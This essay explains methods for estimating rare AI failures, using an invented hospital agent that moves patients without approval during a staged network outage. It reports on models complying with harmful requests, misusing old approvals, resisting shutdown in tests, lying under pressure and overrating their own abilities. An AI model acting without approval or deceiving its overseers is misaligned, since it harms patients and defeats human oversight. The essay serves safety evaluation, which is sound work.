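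Fleets have grown since 2016. KQED reports that Waymo has about 3,000 cars, and at the same pace, that many would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a company builds up that mileage by carrying passengers, so the evidence arrives after the decision to carry them, which it was supposed to inform. Most of the miles also come from ordinary days, so a fleet could drive all of them without encountering a city-wide power cut.

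### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they test a model on perhaps a thousand queries and the public then sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from each test query than whether the model failed.

Some researchers use the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 times, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for compliance. A single test would almost certainly record a refusal, as it would for a request with a probability of zero. Knowing the probabilities lets researchers see that the first request is more likely to produce a harmful answer.

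Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method uses the highest ones in a small sample to forecast how high they will go in a larger one:

1. Take a sample of queries and find the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out the very small probabilities.
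3. Rank the scores. In a sample of 1,000, a share of about 1/1,000 of queries reaches the highest score, 2/1,000 reaches the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that reach the score ψ.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use.

The last step gives the score that about one query in *n* will reach, and converting it back gives the forecast probability *Q*:

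ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

(The paper prints the first of these formulas with the sign of *b* reversed, but its previous line implies the version here.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, one of the three, which makes the line in step 4 nearly straight at high scores. They give an intuition for this assumption and check it against data, but they do not prove it.

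An invented example shows the arithmetic, using two points instead of ten. In a sample of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.5. For 100,000 queries the formula gives a score of −1.41, and *Q* is about 0.017. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction, here two-thirds:

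| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked for one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

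Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared them with the results on larger sets that stood in for real use. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

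Across all the sizes tested, from samples as small as 100 to sets as large as 90,000, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the difference between a 10⁻²⁰ and a 10⁻²³ chance of failure has no practical importance, but an error of that size would matter a great deal if the true chance were 1%.

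A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecast too low 72% of the time. The extreme-value method forecast too low 34% of the time. This is an advantage for safety, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which researchers can calculate without running the model many times, but real instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled hundreds of answers per query and searched them for a key term. The forecasts for the worst query were typically accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but the largest set had only 10,000 queries.

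In another experiment, closer to the hospital's problem, the researchers varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a more open situation.

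The method depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can change the forecast considerably. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures may not apply to newer ones. Jones and colleagues expect that the method could extend to billions of queries, but this is hard to check, and their evidence covers increases of up to about a thousandfold.

### Making rare failures common

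The extreme-value method requires elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when failures are rare. If each answer to a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a failure, a researcher needs about 100,000 answers to see ten failures. *Importance sampling*, an old statistical technique, can reduce the number of answers needed.

Instead of waiting for the model to fail, the researcher builds an altered version that fails often. She samples answers from the altered version and gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of that answer from the original model divided by its probability from the altered one. With *k* answers, the estimated failure rate is

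(1/*k*) × the sum of the weights of the failures.

Suppose the altered version fails in 200 of 500 answers, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to give each of those 200. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 200 / (500 × 4,000), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, studied an early version of this problem in 2024. They estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Importance sampling was the best method they tried. Later researchers have extended the idea to whole answers.

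Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built their altered models by activation steering. They measured the difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference as the model wrote. Too much steering makes the altered model so unlike the original that the weights vary wildly, so they also tuned the steering strength and when to switch back to the original.

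They tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, the ordinary samples they used for comparison had 10,000 answers per request. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would appear in such a sample about once on average, so the comparison is rather weak for the rarest failures.

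The experiments also showed that testing only one answer per request can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, but the altered version makes only the first kind of failure more common. In 500 answers, the researcher will probably see hundreds of the first kind and none of the second, so her estimate will be about half the true rate. If a failure of the second kind does appear, it will have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but most individual estimates would be too low.

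This matters for the hospital agent because it could fail by reusing an old approval or by treating silence as consent. An altered version that mostly did one of these would give a poor estimate of the total failure rate. The group would also need access to the model's internal workings to build such a version, which a hospital that buys an agent seldom has, though its vendor might.

### Newer methods with larger claims

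In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri propose a different way to use an altered model. They take a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed and blend it with the original in varying proportions. They then measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original. For instance, if a blend that is 60% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 80% original complies 1% of the time, the forecast for the original is 0.1%. They found this trend by observation and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

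The thirtyfold reduction in runs is narrower than the title suggests. Pernice and Aranguri selected requests that one small model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. Sorting well does not require accurate rates, since a method that overestimated every rate tenfold would sort the requests just as well. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they apparently used a simpler version without Angell and colleagues' tuning.

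Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report a larger gain. They train the altered model to make the rare event more common, while limiting how much it differs from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for training. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

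This is impressive for events as rare as one in a billion, and the test was stricter than the other studies' because the researchers had reliable figures for the true probabilities. They got these figures by using small models and easily defined events, such as whether certain words or word fragments appear. It is much harder to say exactly when an agent has misused an approval, or to find the true rate at which it does so over several hours of work.

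Researchers can also search for rare failures without access to a model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages. It finds the worst tenth of responses, for example, then generates prompts similar to those that produced them and finds the worst tenth of the new responses. After three such stages, it reaches a level of severity that has a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, and it can do this with a few hundred prompts. The paper applies the method to wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, in 12 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

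### The inputs behind each rate

All these methods save tests, but none of them removes the need for future inputs to resemble the ones that researchers sampled.

| Method | What it measured | Inputs the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | The highest rate compatible with a clean record | Situations like those in the tests |
| Jones and colleagues | The worst query among many | Queries from the same source as the sample |
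| Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to a query | The exact wording of that query |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Which requests the model would ever comply with | The exact requests tested |
| Yang and colleagues | The chance of a rare event in the output | One fixed input |
| Eshra and colleagues | The chance of an extreme response | Prompts from one artificial source |

Jones and colleagues say that they assume test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that they did not study what happens when the source changes. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. They found that the probabilities varied substantially when they generated the prompts differently.

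A small change in wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was less than 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Likewise, the hospital agent might respond differently to "request timed out" and "no response received", although both messages describe the same outage.

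Developers can deal with some of this variation by sampling many wordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they divided the requests at random, so both parts came from the same source.

A new kind of emergency violates that condition. Suppose the hospital group measures the chance that the agent acts without approval on each of 1,000 ordinary requests, and forecasts that the highest chance among the year's 200,000 decisions will be 0.5%. In all 1,000 requests, a clinician answered within a few minutes, so the forecast would cover the year's most awkward ordinary request, perhaps one involving two patients with the same name, but not a request that nobody answers. In the staged runs where the network accepted requests and returned nothing, the agent failed 72% of the time.

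The methods can still help with emergencies if the group samples versions of the emergency. It could write several hundred versions of the outage, varying the error messages, the casualties and the old approvals in the log, and then forecast the worst result across many thousands of similar versions. The group would learn much more from this than from 50 runs of one version. The forecast would still depend on the group's idea of an outage, and a real one might differ in a way that nobody thought to vary.

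### When a rate goes further than its evidence

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital group that its agent acts without approval "less than once in a million decisions, with 95% confidence". By the rule of three, the vendor would need three million independent tests without a failure to support that claim by testing alone. If it ran only 10,000 tests, they could support an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 at best, and the vendor must have relied on a forecast or an assumption to claim a lower rate.

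The claim could still be right, since the vendor may have used one of the newer methods. If so, the group can ask how far it extended the results. A forecast from 10,000 decisions to a million covers a hundredfold increase, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested on their own queries, but a forecast from 1,000 decisions to a billion covers a millionfold increase, which is far outside that range. A careful vendor would also have made a forecast from part of its data and checked it against the rest.

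The group should also ask for the number of tests in each condition, because a large total can include few tests of a particular condition. Suppose 30 out of 10,000 tests included a request that nobody answered. If the system passed all 30, the upper limit on its failure rate in that condition is about 10%.

Other warning signs are easy to check. The vendor may have tested an earlier version of the agent, counted thousands of near-identical runs as independent, or given a failure rate per message when a single incident involves hundreds of messages. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per message, an incident with 500 messages has about a 5% chance of at least one failure, even if the emergency does not make failures more likely.

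Once the vendor has answered, the group can rewrite the claim to match the evidence. It might read: "In 10,000 tests of the current version, in which a clinician answered every request, the agent never acted without approval, so its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.03%." This is less impressive than a claim of one in a million, but the hospital can use it for ordinary days, and readers can see that it does not cover the morning of the train crash.

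## Putting probabilities on what cannot be tested

The hospital group can stage an outage as often as it likes, but its tests give no information about how often a surge of patients will coincide with a broken approval link in the coming year. They give only indirect information about whether the agent will behave on a real ward as it did in the copy. The group has to judge both, and others can check and correct its judgements more easily if they are numbers.

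*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites Mill and Keynes, who doubted that anyone could give a probability to a unique event. Bayesians answer that a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, so it can apply to an event that happens once or never. If the group makes no plan for unapproved transfers during an outage, it is already acting on the belief that they are unlikely, and writing down "2%" at least gives a colleague a specific estimate to dispute.

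### Starting from similar events

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can serve as a starting point. The hard part is choosing the class. A train crash during a network outage might happen once in a century near these hospitals, but the agent would face the same problem if influenza or a coach accident had filled the beds. The invented group therefore searches its records for any surge of patients during the kind of outage that would cut the approval link. It finds two in ten years, or about 20% a year.

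In the staged outage, the agent moved at least one patient without approval in 40% of runs. The chance of this happening in the coming year is then

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8%.

The engineer believed, before any staged run, that the agent would wait 95% of the time. From the same record of outages, he would have calculated

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The eightfold difference comes entirely from an untested belief about the agent, and experience would correct that belief only slowly. Ten years without an unapproved transfer would be only about twice as likely under the engineer's 1% estimate as under the 8% estimate.

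The 20% is uncertain as well. Two events in ten years are compatible with a true rate from one event in 40 years to seven in ten years, so even if the 40% were exact, the yearly chance could be from about 1% to 25%. A broader class, such as all network faults, would supply more cases, but most of them would have happened on quiet nights when the agent had little to do. One reasonable approach is to calculate the figure from two or three classes and investigate why if the results differ widely.

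History can mislead more seriously when it contains no cases of the event being predicted. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) gives the example of Cuba in 1962. American spy planes did not fly over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done such a thing before. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, uses the case to argue that systems trained on past data will miss surprises.

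His example is a good argument against reading "never" as "impossible", but a weaker one against using reference classes. If the hospital had found no surge that coincided with an outage in ten years, the chance of one could still be as high as 26% a year, at 95% confidence. The Soviet record of placing missiles abroad was similarly short, and the analysts had no new photographs to weigh against it.

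### What would make the forecast wrong

Splitting the forecast into conditions lets the group give each part to whoever knows most about it. The network team can estimate how often the link fails, and the emergency department knows how often it overflows. Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier events, so the last one is the chance that the agent acts without approval given a surge and an outage.

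The group should then ask what would make each part of the estimate wrong, and by how much. The 40% assumes that half of real outages return no error message. If only 30% do, the yearly figure falls from 8% to about 5%, and if 90% do, it rises to about 13%. The agent may also have recognised the staged runs as tests. The hospital might take over a site with an older network, which would raise the 20%. The 40% applies to the version of the agent tested before the group changed the rule on old approvals, so the group should replace it once there are results from new runs of the repaired version.

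If a forecaster can think of several reasons why the figure might be too low and none why it might be too high, he may have good reason to raise it, or he may not have looked for reasons to lower it.

### A share for situations not on the list

The 8% covers one route to an unapproved transfer. Suppose similar estimates for everything else on the group's list bring the total to 14% a year. The group must still add some probability for situations that nobody listed.

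The group can estimate that share from its own past. It takes the last 20 incidents involving clinical software, finds the hazard list that was in force before each one, and asks someone who wrote none of the lists to look for a matching entry. Six incidents have no match. If 30% of future incidents also come from outside the list, the listed 14% is only 70% of the total. The total is therefore 0.14 / 0.7, or 20%, and the unlisted share is 6%. (Taking 30% of 14% would give 4.2%, which is too low, because the 30% is a share of all incidents.)

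With only twenty incidents, the true share of missed incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%, which would put the unlisted risk between about 2% and 15% a year. The agent is also newer than most of the software in those records, so the earlier lists may have been more complete than the present one. The estimate is rough, but it is based on records. When people estimate the category by intuition, they tend to make it too small, as the mechanics did with their fault tree.

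### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of this error in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If *H* is the description someone is judging and *A* is the alternative, the judged probability is

*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)),

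where *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. "Unpacking" a description, which means naming the ways it could come true, usually brings more evidence to mind and so raises its share.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital engineer's support for "the agent waits" is 19 and his support for "the agent does not wait" is 1. He therefore estimates a 95% chance that it waits. A colleague then asks him to consider that the agent might reuse an old approval, treat silence as consent, or send orders and flag them for review. His support for not waiting rises to 5, and his estimate falls to 19/24, or 79%. If she also asks him to picture the different ways the agent might wait, his support for waiting may rise to 25 and his estimate to 83%, although he has learned nothing new about the agent at any point.

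In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half the physicians divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, which logically should have matched the first group's 50%. The first group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the second gave it 16%.

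Naming possibilities can also push an estimate too high. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

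The four outcomes cover every possibility, but the averages add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. When there were only two possibilities, the estimates added up to 99%. Medical students who judged the man's chance of surviving his stay said 78%, and others who judged his chance of dying said 21%. So people neglect alternatives that the question leaves unnamed, rather than simply inflating whatever they are asked about.

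Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in their fault-tree study, where people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. A hospital could inflate its estimate of network trouble in the same way by listing forty network faults and giving each a probability of 1%.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely a cheerful, animal-loving girl was to hate some types of pet. The average estimate was 56%. It hardly changed when the question mentioned a likely example, such as tarantulas, but it fell to 45% with an unlikely one, such as horses. The researchers think people judge a category by its typical members, and that an atypical example lowers the average. The finding comes from only seven usable questions,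 but it contradicts the prediction that unpacking can't lower an estimate. If the nurse had illustrated "the agent does not wait" with something far-fetched, she might have made the engineer more confident.

Unpacking therefore helps people find neglected possibilities, but it is unreliable for judging how probable they are. The group can unpack both sides of a question in equal detail and make the probabilities add up to 100%. If a reference class provides a total, the group should divide it among the causes instead of adding up separate estimates for each cause. Telling people to be careful will probably not be enough. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and that instructions to avoid the likely sources of bias did not help.

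### Practice, feedback and several forecasters

The best evidence that people can get better at this comes from forecasting tournaments run in the 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, answered questions such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013, and soon learned whether they had been right. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that on more than 400 questions over four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. The competitors included an official control group, other research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

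The project trained its forecasters, combined their answers, and selected the most accurate people, known as superforecasters. The overall figures reflect the combined effect of all three methods, so they don't show how much a hospital would gain from a training course alone.

Combining forecasts is the easiest of these for the hospital to copy. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) recommends taking a weighted average of the forecasts' log-odds. Suppose that before the staged runs three people forecast the chance that the agent will act without approval. The engineer says 5%, a network technician 40% and the ward manager 70%. Their log-odds are −2.94, −0.41 and 0.85, which average −0.83 with equal weights, or about 30%. The agent acted without approval in 40% of runs. At that rate, the combined forecast would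 have had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with an average of 0.31 for the three separate forecasts. The technician alone would have done slightly better, at 0.24, but nobody knew beforehand whose forecast would be best. Once the forecasters have track records, the hospital can give more weight to those who have been more accurate.

This works only if the forecasts are at least partly independent. If all three people read the engineer's memo first, averaging their answers mostly reproduces the engineer's. They should write their forecasts down separately, and as numbers instead of words. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock told a conference that June that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that well-known experts have little incentive to be more exact.

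### How far the skill reaches

IARPA asked about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely, and most of its questions were due to resolve soon. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their methods work for rare, extreme events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. The evidence on longer-range forecasts is mixed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examined judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

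Splitting a forecast helps here. An unapproved transfer during an outage this year has a probability of 8%, which is just outside the range in which the tournaments showed skill, and the outcome will usually be uninformative. The staff could also forecast whether the agent will fail in a particular staged run, where the probability is 40% and the result is known by the afternoon. They could make a few such forecasts every month and see their scores, but this practice would do little to improve their estimate of how a real outage differs from a staged one.

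*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) suggests two weaker checks for forecasts whose outcomes will never be known. Good judges should give similar answers to similar questions (consistency) and different answers to different ones (discrimination). If the engineer says 95% for both an ordinary slow reply and a total outage, he is probably not thinking about the outage. A person can pass both checks and still be consistently wrong.

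AI experts can still forecast AI poorly. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks measure ability, so this doesn't show that experts also misjudge how agents behave in emergencies. However, underrating an agent's abilities can make people too sure that it is safe.

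### Asking the model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast their own behaviour. They ran 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine sets of tests for behaviours such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking a policy while using tools. For each set, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in different situations, then correlated those rates with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the rates perfectly, and 0 means there was no linear relation between the two.

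| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, with its own past results | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
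| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models apparently had a rough idea of how AI assistants behave but almost no special knowledge of themselves. Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. The largest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better than the small ones at describing themselves, although the study was too small to rule out a slight improvement.

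This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a strong model's stated probability predicts many of its other answers. But they asked models about a patient or a player, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their own habits. A model can judge a case consistently without having any record of how often it gives in to pressure, so the agent's statement that it would wait is not much reassurance. If the hospital wants to use the agent's answers at all, it should describe the outage and ask what the right action is, or ask how often AI agents in general would act without approval.

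Results from other companies' agents would probably not help the group, even though other models' behaviour was the best predictor overall in the table. In the tests most like the hospital's problem, where agents had to follow a policy while using tools, models differed so much that the others' average behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's. New scenarios that a model wrote from a description of the test were also poor predictors, with an average correlation of 0.14, so there is reason to build staged outages from the hospital's own systems and records.

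Models also misjudge whether they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success, though most could distinguish easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine contracts in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of success. A model that put its chance at 80% would expect to gain an average of 60 cents per contract, when the true average was zero. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor results came from overestimating their chances. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet ones, learned from failure and declined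 more contracts, but all of them remained overconfident.

The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer coding jobs. An agent's reports of rising confidence two hours into an outage may therefore not be evidence that things are going well. These were 2025 models judging their own programming skill, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

Models may be much better at predicting the world than at predicting themselves. ForecastBench, a project led by Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, and Tetlock said at the June conference that AI may soon be very close to the best humans or better than them. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a separate model that read another model's past results predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, better than the model itself did. The hospital could reasonably add a model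 other than the agent to its pool of forecasters.

### The dispute over extreme events

A more basic objection applies to any single probability, however well calibrated. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) discussed quantities for which a few extreme cases make up most of the total. They called the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks a "masquerade". In one such distribution, 85% of cases fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it. Pandemic deaths, they say, are more extreme still. The chance of a loss larger than *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α), and when α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the observed average never settles, however much data is collected. They prefer to study the shape of the extremes, as the Netherlands does when it builds dykes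 for the highest seas rather than average ones.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments weren't designed for that purpose, and argued that precautions require probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and reserve their strictest precautions for fat-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system. But people can describe genetically modified crops or a particle collider as threats of that kind, and society can't prepare fully for every such threat. Choosing among them means judging which are more likely. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the value of accuracy with rough figures for tournament-style questions. To catch half of the real threats, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases without a threat, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%.

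In their answer, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, separate the chance of passing a threshold from the harm that follows. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that harm exceeds *x*, the expected harm from events beyond a threshold *K* is

*K* · *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

Multiplying the probability by the harm at the threshold gives only the first term. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of harming more than ten patients. The first term is 0.1 patients a year. If α = 3, the total is 0.15, so the error is small. If α = 1.1, the total is 1.1, eleven times the first term, and if α = 1, it is infinite. A forecaster could estimate the 1% correctly without knowing which of these values of α applies.

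The mathematics is sound, and it means that a good record on yes-or-no questions is not evidence of skill at judging the size of disasters. It doesn't show that the probability is useless, because if the shape of the tail is fixed and the expected harm is finite, a risk that is ten times as likely has ten times the expected harm. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision, and it may well not. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had gone from 1% to 10%. Each side picked an example that suits it. A rough ordering of risks is much more useful for planning precautions than a refinement of two percentage points, but it is not known whether anyone can provide even a rough ordering for very rare events, and Tetlock and colleagues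 have not shown that they can.

If the harm the agent can do has a low limit, that limit and a single probability describe the hospital's risk fairly well. For example, if the agent can order at most 40 transfers before technicians suspend it, an 8% chance of trouble means an average of at most 3.2 unapproved transfers a year from this cause. The limit of 40 assumes that technicians can still log in during an outage. A limit is also no help if it is very high, as in a pandemic, where the limit is the world's population.

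The objection applies more strongly to the vendor. If it sells the same agent to 500 hospitals, one faulty update could affect all of them in the same week. Agents that can recruit one another, as OpenAI's did through their message board, are even more like the multiplying processes that worry Taleb and colleagues. Adding up 500 separate hospital forecasts would give the right average number of failures but would not show the chance that they all happen at once.

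Both sides accept that forecasts of extreme risks need a whole probability distribution. The group can ask its forecasters for the chance of at least 1, at least 10 and at least 40 unapproved transfers in a year. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such questions, because it heavily penalizes a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that then happens. If the event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties differ more, at 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

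## Using forecasts to prepare for emergencies

The invented hospital group has two estimates of the chance that its agent will move patients without approval during an outage in the coming year. The estimate from the staged runs is 8%, and the one implied by the engineer's earlier belief is 1%. The difference matters only if the group would act differently on each figure and has to act before the outage. Every ward should have paper bed lists at either figure because they cost so little, and the group can wait until after an incident to decide how to compensate patients. But it would have to pay in advance for a standby desk, where staff could suspend the agent and assign beds by telephone at any hour, because it couldn't hire and train them once an emergency began.

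### When protection is worth its price

Suppose the desk costs 200,000 dollars a year and would avert a loss of 4 million dollars if the agent acted without approval. Call the cost *C*, the loss *L* and the probability *p*. With the desk, the group pays *C* every year. Without it, the group loses *L* with probability *p*, which averages *pL* a year. The desk is worthwhile if *C* is less than *pL*, or

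*p* > *C*/*L*.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lecture notes illustrate the ratio with a gardener who pays to protect rose bushes from frost. For the desk, the threshold is 200,000 / 4,000,000, or 5%.

At 8%, the expected loss is 320,000 dollars a year, so the desk saves 120,000 on average. At 1%, the expected loss is 40,000, so the desk wastes 160,000 on average. If the true figure is 8% and the group trusts the engineer, his overconfidence costs the group an expected 120,000 dollars a year.

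An error in the forecast does harm only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. A forecast of 8%, for example, leads to the same decision as one of 20%. Confusing 4% with 6% would change the decision, but that mistake would cost only $40,000 a year.

The group can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to spend on better information. Suppose it thinks 8% and 1% are equally likely to be right. The average is 4.5%, so it would go without the desk and expect to lose 180,000 dollars a year. If it could find out which figure was right, it would pay 200,000 dollars for the desk at 8%, and go without it at 1% and expect to lose 40,000. The average expected cost would then be 120,000 dollars. Finding out is therefore worth up to 60,000 dollars a year, which would pay for many staged runs.

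The answer also depends on the other inputs:

| Assumption | Expected loss averted per year | Cost of the desk | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures, at 8% | 320,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| The desk costs more | 320,000 | 350,000 | No |
| The desk averts a loss of only 2 million | 160,000 | 200,000 | No |
| Only 30% of real outages are silent, so the chance is 5.4% | 218,000 | 200,000 | Barely |
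| A repair cuts the agent's failure rate in an outage from 40% to 10% | 80,000 | 200,000 | No |
| The engineer's 1% is right, but the desk also averts a loss of 1 million when the agent waits | 230,000 | 200,000 | Yes |

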